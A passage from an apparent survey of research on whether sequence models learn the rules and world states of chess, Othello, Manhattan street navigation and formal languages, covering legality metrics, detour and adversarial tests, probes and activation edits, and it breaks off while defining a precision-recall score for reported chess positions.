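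The test used 1,000 sequences of moves from the start of games, each 51 to 100 moves long and absent from the training data. To each sequence, the researchers added the start square of the player's next move, excluding pawn moves, and recorded the end square to which the model gave the highest probability. Suppose the start square is f1, where a bishop can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the player chose b5 and the model predicts c4, the prediction is legal but fails on exact match. If the model predicts g2, where the bishop's own side has a pawn, the prediction is neither legal nor an exact match.

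The model predicted the end square of the move played in 52.0% of cases, a different legal square in 45.7%, and an illegal square in 2.3%. Exact match therefore counts 48.0% of the predictions as wrong, although about 95% of those were legal. A random choice among the legal end squares would match the player's move 19.6% of the time, so the model had also learned something about which moves people tend to play.

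Exact match can even misrank players by how well they know the rules. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained the network on smaller sets of games. With 15,000 games, it matched the player's move 26.7% of the time, more often than the random legal player did, but 26.0% of its predictions were illegal, while the random player makes only legal moves.

| Training games | Exact match | Legal | Piece can't move that way | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
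|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 26.7% | 74.0% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 42.2% | 92.9% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 52.0% | 97.7% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The last three columns count errors per 1,000 predictions. Mistakes about how a piece moves almost vanished with more data. The other two kinds declined more slowly, probably because avoiding them requires the model to work out from the moves where several pieces stand at once.

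The share of legal moves fell from 97.7% to 91.9% when the researchers prompted the model with a piece that the player could have moved but didn't. The positions were the same, so the board was no harder to track. Part of the drop comes from the mix of pieces, because kings made up 13% of the original prompts and 32% of the new ones, and a king can easily step onto an attacked square. But at the model's original error rates for king moves and for positions with the king in check, the new mix would have raised the number of moves that leave the king in check from 12 to only about 21, and it rose to 49. Rooks also ran into other pieces more often, in 17 of 267 prompts compared with 3 of 355.

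The rest of the drop probably reflects how unnatural the new moves are. In one example, a queen's only legal move was to block a check on a square where it could be captured. A model that applied the rules to the board would find such a move as easily as a good one. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that their model partly mimics its training games instead of computing whether a path is clear or a king is safe.

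They also measured whether the model could find all the legal squares for a piece. If there are R of them, R-precision is the share of the model's R most probable squares that are legal. For the bishop on f1, R is 5, so a model with four legal squares among its top five would score 80%. The average was 85.6% for the pieces that players moved and 83.8% for the others. Any score below 100% means that the model ranked an illegal square above a legal one. These errors fit Balogh and Jelasity's point that good games don't teach a model to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones.

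Results from a variant of the model suggest that its errors arise more from working out where a piece can move than from locating the piece. In training, 15% of the variant's moves included a letter for the type of piece, so the researchers could prompt it with N, for example, and see where it placed a knight. It named the square of a movable piece of the right type 100.0% of the time when the player moved that type next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. But when it had to give an end square for a piece that the player hadn't chosen, only 93.1% of its answers were legal.

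### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A street map makes it easier than chess does to test whether a model treats different routes to one place alike, because taxis often pass the same corners, while chess positions rarely recur after 50 moves. Vafa and colleagues built a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labeled with one of eight compass directions. A ride consists of an origin, a destination, a series of directions and an end marker. A turn is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction, and the end marker is legal only at the destination. An intersection has about two legal directions on average, so a direction picked at random from the eight would be legal about 27% of the time.

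The researchers made three training sets. The first contains 2.9 million shortest paths between places where real taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. The second has 31 million shortest paths recomputed with random delays on the streets to imitate varying traffic. The third has 91 million random walks of up to 100 steps. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data.

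| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| with 1% random detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| with 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| with 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
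| with 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. For origins and destinations it had not seen together, the shortest-paths model produced the true shortest path 97% of the time. But by its compression score, it treated only one in ten pairs of routes to the same place alike. Its exact-match, legality and validity scores were all close to 100%, and on their own they would suggest that it had learned the map.

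The detour test shows that this matters in practice. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal move that still let the taxi reach its destination within 100 moves. Training routes in the shortest-paths set average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes should contain one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined the route.

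After a detour, the taxi's intersection and destination are ordinary, but its route so far is unusual because no shortest path contains a wrong turn. That history would not affect a model that updated the taxi's position and then used a map. The detour test checks only the routes that the model produces, so unlike compression and distinction, it needs no acceptance threshold.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the models' routes imply. They collected 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections from each model, and an algorithm combined each model's routes into a map. The algorithm used real streets as long as a route was legal. At an illegal turn, it added an invented street, choosing the one that made the largest number of the following turns legal. The map from the random-walks model was a tangle of invented streets. Some ran in a direction that contradicted their label,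 and others would have needed flyovers.

A model with a correct map might produce a similarly tangled reconstruction if it sometimes wrote down the wrong direction. To check this, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. The model's errors therefore follow some pattern, but this control can't establish that they come from a wrong map.

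### A good map and a lost taxi

*World Modeling in Transformers* re-examined the random-walks model and concluded instead that it had a nearly complete map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the model's activations that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. For 99.4%, the activation pattern representing the intersection implied exactly the right set of legal turns.

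The illegal turns happened mostly on rides unlike those in the training data. The random walks in the training data had a median distance of 9 moves between origin and destination, compared with 32 in the rides used to draw the map. Situations where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test, but 57.4% of the illegal turns. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and others interfere with it, so the model may choose a turn that would be legal at another intersection.

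Losing track of the current position would also explain the result of the error-matched control. Random corruptions are spread over all the routes, but a model that has lost track of its position makes errors late in long rides and chooses directions that would be valid at another intersection. Because the algorithm adds a nonexistent street for every illegal move, its output can't be used to distinguish this kind of error from an incorrectly learned map.

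The researchers tested their explanation by adding the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harsher detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. More than a quarter of the detoured rides still failed.

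The study also found a reason why legality rates can overstate how well a model tracks its position. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns in the model. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and it often recovers its position before making an illegal turn, so a legality check misses the error.

Driving legally and reaching the destination depended on different parts of the model. When the researchers removed the part of its activations that encodes the direction of the goal, at least 99.5% of turns remained legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations at least 18 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

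### Random and expert training data

The more favorable conclusion applies only to the model trained on random walks. *World Modeling in Transformers* found that the position could be reliably read off for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1% in the noisy shortest-paths model. In the harsher detour test, these models completed 0.0% and 0.2% of rides. The original conclusion that these two models had not recovered the map still looks right.

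Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, a two-player game played with disks on an 8-by-8 board. They tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, 5% of the championship model's games remained legal throughout, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. The championship model's preferences among legal moves may explain part of its low recall, but they do not explain its illegal moves after a detour.

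Expert data leave out most of what the rules allow. A shortest path is only one of the routes between two intersections, and a model can learn to reproduce such paths without learning what would happen after a wrong turn. Random data contain many histories that lead to the same state and many continuations from it. A model needs this variety to learn that the allowed continuations depend only on the state.

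The amount of data and the size of the model are possible confounders. The random-walks set has 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest-paths set only 120 million, and the random-walks model has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) compared with 89 million. But these differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The noisy set has 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the plain shortest-paths set, and was also used to train the larger network. That model did no better than the plain shortest-paths model on compression and slightly worse under detours. A cleaner comparison would be to train the same network on equal amounts of each kind of data.

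The random-walks model, however, takes inefficient routes. On a sample of 120 trips, they averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length. If researchers scored both models by exact match with the shortest path, the shortest-paths model would score much higher, although it has the worse map. Structural consistency metrics instead favor the random-walks model because it can navigate anywhere in the city.

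The training objective can also create illegal shortcuts. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* gives the example of two paths that end in the same place, A→C→E and B→D→E. A simple linear model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the steps it had seen. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the connection from A to D, which appears in neither path. C and D both lead to E, so training on the later step pushed the model to treat them alike. The paper calls these shortcuts structural hallucinations and proposes training the model's predicted internal states to match the states it reaches later in the sequence.

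### Breaking one rule to test another

Artificial languages let researchers test rules one at a time, whereas chess and street maps combine many rules. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six languages, each defined by two rules. In the language aⁿbⁿ (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first.

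The researchers then gave the model a prompt that already broke one of the rules, such as bbaab. No continuation can put the a's first, but adding one more a gives equal numbers of a's and b's. If the model does this, it has extended the counting rule to a kind of string that never occurred in its training data. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Chance is the score of a model that picks every symbol with equal probability.

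| Language | Rule that the prompt leaves intact | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | as many a's as b's | 15% | 66% | 38% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal numbers of a, b and c | 0.3% | 19% | 7% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | brackets paired and nested | 13% | 98% | 54% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses | brackets paired | 13% | 98% | 100% |
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50% | 45% | 86% |
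| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50% | 7% | 100% |

The transformer did far better than chance on the first four languages and failed on the last two. It had not learned the even-number rule, so these were not really failures to extrapolate. On ordinary prompts from the fifth language, it followed the rule only 39% of the time, compared with 93% for the LSTM. Earlier research had found that transformers have trouble telling odd from even.

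The two networks had almost the same test loss on that language, 0.277 and 0.276, although only one of them followed a rule. Test loss measures how well a model predicts the next symbol on average, and researchers routinely use it to compare language models. If most symbols in a string are unpredictable, mistakes on the few that depend on the rule raise the loss only slightly.

Scoring each rule separately can also give a high score to a model that does nothing. A simple linear model scored 100% on the order of the letters in aⁿbⁿ because it ended every string immediately and so never put a letter in the wrong place. It scored 28% on the counting rule. The published scores also somewhat overstate the performance of all the networks, since they are the highest values reached during training and cover only the strings that a model finished.

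What a model should do with a broken prompt is debatable. Such a prompt has already put the automaton in its reject state, so no continuation can be legal, and a model that had learned the language perfectly could continue in any way. All the networks except the linear one followed both rules on ordinary prompts in aⁿbⁿ, so a low score in the table doesn't show that they had failed to learn the language. A high score is more informative, because it suggests that the model has learned the counting rule as separate from the order of the letters.

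Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled reason to call one continuation rational. They propose an ideal learner that prefers the simplest explanation of its training data, and argue that it would tend to apply simple rules to broken prompts too. The transformer's progress in training on aⁿbⁿ fits this idea. The model first favored strings with the a's before the b's, regardless of how many there were of each, and only later narrowed these to strings with equal numbers.

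### Chess positions that the training data could not contain

The same research group later applied the idea to chess. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each labeled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. They excluded from training every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones.

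| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

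The model's rate of legal moves fell much less than its agreement with Stockfish. On the boards crowded with knights, it chose Stockfish's move only 2% of the time, and exact match alone would suggest that it did not know how to play. Yet nine out of ten of its moves were still legal. Agreement would have fallen somewhat even if the boards had not been unusual, because puzzles usually have a single good move and starting positions have several.

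In the shuffled starting positions, the pawns stand on their usual squares, so a player who always advanced the king's pawn two squares would score 100% for legality, a higher score than the model's. Whole games are a better test. In tournament games of Chess960, 99.36% of the model's moves were legal, and in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% were. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves at these rates would finish 77% of Chess960 games without an illegal move, but only 19% of Horde games.

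The model's only errors on the puzzles with promoted pieces were in four positions where it moved a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is to shield its own king. It avoided this mistake in the other 338 positions with a pinned piece. Attacks on the king also caused many errors in the earlier chess model of Toshniwal and colleagues, but that model had to keep track of the board as well as apply the rules. Mészáros and colleagues gave their model the current board, so their results are evidence only about applying the rules.

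### From small models to general ones

Next-token prediction can teach a model rules, since a model can learn to play legal chess from move lists alone. But a model can also score well on ordinary tests without learning the rules, as when it finds shortest paths but breaks down after one detour. Both conclusions are about what can happen, so they apply to language models in general, while the percentages apply only to the networks and datasets tested.

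Conclusions are harder to draw when a model has already been trained on other text. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) started from small models already trained on general text. Without further training, none of the ten models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, produced a legal move when given a list of chess pieces and their squares. They may not have known the rules, or they may only have failed to answer in the required notation. After training on a million chess examples, a model with 125 million parameters nearly always proposed a legal move in test positions. A model trained on the same examples, but with the stated goal removed from the instructions, proposed a legal move only 60% of the time on a separate set of problems that ask for check or checkmate in one move.

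The training data help to explain the gap. The full collection had 10 million examples but only about 80,000 different combinations of position and move, so each appeared about 125 times on average. Most of the test positions must also have been in the training set, so the model could have succeeded by recalling them. Fauber kept the duplicates to avoid changing the distribution of positions. Outsiders cannot make this calculation for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

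Unlike these small models, general-purpose models have also been trained on text that explains the rules of chess, and they can work through a problem in writing before they answer or write a program that checks their moves. The small models had to answer directly, so a failure to track a long taxi ride in one pass is weak evidence about a model that can write down its position after every turn.

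Larger models do not always follow the rules better. Among the models trained on random walks in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a narrower network stayed on the streets in 96.7% of rides, compared with 91.5% for the large one, and it also handled detours better. The study notes that its world has finitely many states and fully predictable moves, and leaves more complicated settings to future research.

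The effect of expert data may be the finding most likely to carry over to general models. Published chess games are mostly between people who were trying to win, and written directions mostly describe sensible routes. If a general model learned a game only from such examples, it would have the same gaps as the championship Othello model. Only tests on general models can show whether written rules and step-by-step reasoning fill those gaps.

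## Searching for positions where a model breaks the rules

A legality rate is an average over the positions tested, but soundness requires the model to choose a legal move in every legal position. One illegal choice refutes soundness, so a researcher trying to find one has no reason to draw positions at random. If a model errs in one position in a million, a tester would need about three million random positions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. A program that reads the model's probabilities and steers the game toward positions where an illegal move looks likely may need only a few dozen moves. The program's success rate doesn't measure how often the model errs in ordinary play, because a search can succeed in nine games out of ten against a model that plays almost every ordinary game legally.

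### An opponent that plays for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity set up such a search as a game of chess. The searching program plays White and the model plays Black. White always plays legally, and the search succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or ends the game when it isn't over. At each turn the program does the following:

1. It lists White's legal moves.
2. It adds each one in turn to the record of the game and computes the model's probabilities for the reply.
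3. It ignores the legal replies and notes the probability of the likeliest illegal one.
4. It plays the move for which that probability is highest.

If s is the record so far, W(s) the set of legal moves after it and M(b | s) the probability that the model gives to move b, the program chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \;\; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

For example, suppose the moves so far in the two-column game are LR and the opponent faces No-three, the player that chooses at random but never picks a column three times in a row. If the opponent plays L, the left column is full, and No-three still picks it half the time. If the opponent plays R, the right column is full, but No-three won't pick it because the last two moves were both R. The formula gives 1/2 for L and 0 for R, so the opponent plays L.

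Balogh and Jelasity compared this opponent with four weaker ones. One plays random legal moves. Another plays the legal move that the model rates most probable, so the model in effect plays both sides while the program corrects White's mistakes. A third plays the least probable legal move, as in the harsher detour tests. The last plays the move that makes a probe least accurate at reading the board from the model's activations.

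They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games with Stockfish as White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

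The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to give equal probability to every legal option, which gives it direct information about what the rules allow. The other two are these same objectives with a board probe added and trained together with the model.

### High legality rates and lost games

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then played 1,000 games against each model, starting each game from the first 10 moves of a game in the model's training data. They also tested the Lichess model from random openings. The table gives the share of games in which next-token models failed.

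| White plays the legal move that … | 10 million random games | Lichess, human openings | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes an illegal reply likeliest | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| comes up at random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| misleads the board probe most | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| the model rates least probable | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| the model rates most probable | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

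The model trained on 10 million random games had a legality rate of 99.86%. Its games against the strongest opponent lasted about 51 moves after the opening, of which about 26 were the model's replies. If errors were independent and occurred at the ordinary rate, the model would make an illegal move in 3.6% of these games, but it made one in 97.2%.

These mistakes included both illegal moves and false endings. The model made an illegal move in 44.5% of the games and wrongly ended the game in 50.2%. Every random game in the model's training data runs to a proper finish, so a false ending is an error about the position, though a different one from an illegal move.

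The Lichess model seemed much more robust. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because it imitates good players, which keeps its games close to ones it has seen. The length of its games supports this explanation. Against random moves, they lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 107 for the model trained on random games, probably because it quickly checkmated such a weak opponent. Shorter games gave it fewer chances to make an illegal move.

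Random openings removed much of this protection. The strongest opponent's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had not captured the game's abstract transition rules, which are the same after any opening. The model did better when White played the moves the model rated most probable, completing about two-thirds of the games from 60 random moves (last row of the table).

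### Games longer than any in training

Many of the models broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The Lichess model trained on all the legal options had the highest legality rate of the 24 models, 99.98%, but failed in 91.4% of its games against random moves. It made an illegal move in 15.1% of these games and wrongly ended 1.6%. The remaining failures were presumably outputs that weren't moves, the only other category in the paper's classification. The average game lasted 142 moves including the opening, so most of the failures probably came around the 150-move limit.

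Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length. But the GPT-2-type models they used learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. Such a model could have a sound method for working out the board that fails when it has to use these untrained vectors.

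A second set of 24 models partly supports this explanation. They used the LLaMA design, which encodes positions by rotation instead of learning each one separately, and some could still make legal moves after move 150. But they remained biased toward that length and were less sound overall, with most of their errors before the limit. The strongest opponent beat the LLaMA version of the Lichess next-token model in 65.9% of games. Failures early in a game are therefore better evidence of whether a model has learned the rules than the collapse at 150 moves.

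### Whether such positions are a fair test

Failures against an adversary count even in positions that nobody would reach in practice, because every position in these games is reachable by legal play and the rules of chess apply to all of them. The models also failed without an adversary. When they played both sides from an ordinary opening, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games failed in 26.3% of games and the Lichess model in 42.7%.

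The Lichess figure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. When White played the model's preferred moves, the model made an illegal move in 3.0% of games but ended 21.2% early. About 70% of the human games in its training data stop before checkmate or a forced draw, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. Balogh and Jelasity count an early ending as a rule violation, but resigning is legal in chess, and a model trained on these games has learned that they can stop at any time.

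Another objection is that one failure proves a model imperfect but is little evidence about its competence. This is correct for soundness. For someone who wants a model to play ordinary games, the Lichess model's rate of 99.85% legal moves is more useful than its record against an adversary. But the search found many failures. Looking one move ahead was enough to beat the random-games model from almost all of the 1,000 openings. The search also worked when the models sampled from their four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, and its success rate against the Lichess next-token model then rose to 65.4%.

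The models are given a list of moves, not a board, so an illegal move may come from tracking the board incorrectly or from failing to apply a rule. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving one of the opponent's, clearly points to a tracking error. Moving a pinned piece could come from either cause. The models made more ambiguous errors, such as moving a blocked piece or moving a piece in the wrong direction, against the strongest opponent than against the weaker ones. Output alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart, which is one reason to look inside the network.

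### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, each new disk must trap one or more of the opponent's disks in a straight line between itself and another of the player's disks. The trapped disks then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million random games, and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games. They also trained a model after removing all games that started with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain its accuracy.

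They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only weight and add the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on an untrained network, so it could not work out the board from just any activations. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises the possibility that a nonlinear probe itself computes the board from information that the model has not combined.

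Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labeled the disks "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, all 64 squares would be correct on about 77% of boards. A linear probe also worked on a one-layer model in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), so the network doesn't need to be deep for a probe to read the board.

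To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, both teams edited that representation. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one disk changed to the opposite color, then let the model continue. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by just adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

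*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding that a crow calling out legal Othello moves has arranged two kinds of seeds in the pattern of the current board. Making the edits is like moving a seed and hearing the crow's calls change. The effect of the edits is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model's moves depend on the activations that encode the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the idea on seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also found evidence for it.

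### A rule or a bag of heuristics

Being able to read the board from a model doesn't show how the model computes it. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because it would need one layer per move. A game has up to 60 moves, and the model has eight layers. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to have more than one way of finding them.

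The "bag of heuristics" objection is that the model combines many local rules of thumb instead of running one general procedure. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron, identified in earlier research, that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model's board toward marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to those squares, and it can misfire when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, in which case later layers have to correct the mistake.

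Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, these trees accounted for over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test the trees, they switched off the neurons that supposedly detect one particular line of disks that makes a move legal. Outside the center of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that line, compared with 8% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. This suggests that the neurons function partly as the trees describe, but in most positions the model did not rely on them alone to predict the move.

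The objection is strong against the claim that the model's computation is equivalent to the rule, meaning that it updates the same states in the same way, but weaker against the claim that the model obeys the rule. Othello's rule for legal moves is itself a finite list of line patterns, so a network that checked every pattern correctly would never break it. Such a network would break the rule only where its collection of patterns has gaps, and a search like the one in chess is a natural way to find them.

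Training may leave another kind of gap. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes that Othello-GPT's internal board is fragile for positions that have the same legal moves. It traces this to the direct training signal, which favors features that help predict the next move. A difference between two boards that affects only later moves gets less direct support.

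### Information that the model doesn't use

The chess results of Balogh and Jelasity cast more doubt on probes. When they trained a probe together with the next-token model on 10 million random games, the probe read the board with accuracy that rounds to 100%. The strongest opponent still beat this model in 97.6% of games, slightly more often than it beat the model trained without the probe. The opponent designed to mislead the probe made its readings worse, but less than random moves did.

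They also calculated which small change to the last layer's activations would most improve the probe, and which would most improve the move prediction. If the two relied on the same information, these changes should point in similar directions. In all 24 models, the directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

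A third check is easier to interpret. In games against the probe-misleading opponent, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. For the jointly trained Lichess next-token model, only 2.3% would have been. The activations therefore contained enough information to rule out nearly all of the illegal moves the model played.

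Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their models. Their measurements don't establish this, because they probed the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its move, and it may have used the board earlier. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers, starting in the middle of the network. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes similar edits for chess, and applying them layer by layer to the 24 models would be a more direct test. The results do show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that a model's moves follow the rules.

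*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) provides similar evidence from variants of Othello. It reports that every editing method works under the standard rules. In a version without flipping, a single probe can still read the board at every step, but using it to steer the model fails. Another method can change single disks, but only when the researchers fit it to one moment of the game.

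### Other internal signs of an illegal move

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for structure in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In Othello, one move can make another possible by flipping a disk that the later move needs. They treated the attention weights as evidence of such links and tested which moves remain related once others are taken into account. Each test gives a p-value, and they scored the clarity of the resulting pattern as

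$$R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}},$$

where H_ind is the entropy (spread) of the p-values for apparently independent moves and H_dep that for dependent ones. If there is a real structure, the first set should be spread out and the second concentrated near zero, so R should be high.

They tested one model trained on championship Othello and one trained on human chess games, both on random legal games. In both, the share of legal predictions rose with R. For Othello, the difference in R between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant only after 15 to 22 moves. These results are correlational, and unfamiliar sequences might both blur the attention pattern and cause illegal moves. In a more persuasive experiment, removing the attention heads (parallel units of attention) with high scores harmed legality more than removing those with low scores.

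Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how far Othello-GPT's activations shift from one move to the next. A score based only on these shifts was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper leaves open whether the shifts have any causal role. It also reports that the total probability of illegal moves rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. Othello-GPT's error rate of 0.01% counts only its top choice, so sampling from all its probabilities would produce illegal moves far more often.

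### What counterexamples and probes can establish

A counterexample refutes soundness however the model works inside, and anyone with a chess program can check it. A failed search proves much less, because the search may have been weak. For example, the Lichess next-token model survived about 94% of its games against Balogh and Jelasity's probe-misleading opponent, but only about 61% against their main opponent and 52% against a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

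A successful edit shows that the model uses the information a probe reads in the cases tested, but neither the edit nor the probe bounds how often the model breaks the rules elsewhere. Probes are more useful alongside counterexamples, because they can help locate the fault. If the probed board is wrong when the model makes an illegal move, the model may have lost track of the game. If the probed board correctly rules out the move, as it mostly did for the chess models trained on the three largest datasets, the fault more likely lies in how the model uses the board.

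Both methods need access to a model's probabilities or activations. Companies often withhold these for commercial models, so outside researchers have to ask such a model where the pieces are and check its answer.

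## Asking general-purpose models to report the state of a game

In the state reconstruction task, a model reads a list of moves and writes out the resulting position. Chess suits this task well because players already have a standard way to write a position on one line, Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). After the moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, the FEN string is

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

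The first part describes the board row by row, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest gives the player to move (b for Black), the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the current full-move number.

### One wrong character

A scorer can compare the model's string with the true one by exact match, by edit distance, or by the share of the 64 squares that agree. The table shows how these scores change when one character of the string above is wrong. The last column counts how many of Black's 29 legal moves are still legal on the reported board.

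| Error in the reported string | Exact match | Edit distance | Squares right | Shared next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number 3 instead of 2 | 0 | 1 | 64/64 | 29 |
| White to move instead of Black | 0 | 1 | 64/64 | 0 |
| White's king missing | 0 | 1 | 63/64 (98.4%) | 29, or 0 if the checker rejects the board |

Exact match and edit distance penalize the three errors equally, although the first changes no legal moves and the second changes all of them. The second error does not affect the share of correct squares.

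The missing king is also a problem for any comparison of legal moves. White's king doesn't affect what Black can do next in this position, so a checker that only lists moves would find nothing wrong. The checker must first test whether the position is possible. Language models do not do this reliably. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 illegal positions to evaluate and told them to check each one and decline if it broke the rules. Depending on the model, they declined between 44.2% and 96.0% of the time.

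### Comparing the games that could follow

Harang and colleagues score a reported position by the sequences of moves that it permits. Let S be the true state, S̃ the reported one, and A^m(S) the set of sequences of m moves that are legal from S. Listing these sets is impractical because they grow exponentially with m, so the method samples from them. It draws a sequence by choosing at random among the legal moves at each turn, and U(S) stands for the sequences drawn in this way from S. The m-step precision and recall are

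$$p_m = \Pr_{s \sim U(\tilde S)}\big[\,s \in A^m(S)\,\big], \qquad r_m = \Pr_{s \sim U(S)}\big[\,s \in A^m(\tilde S)\,\big].$$

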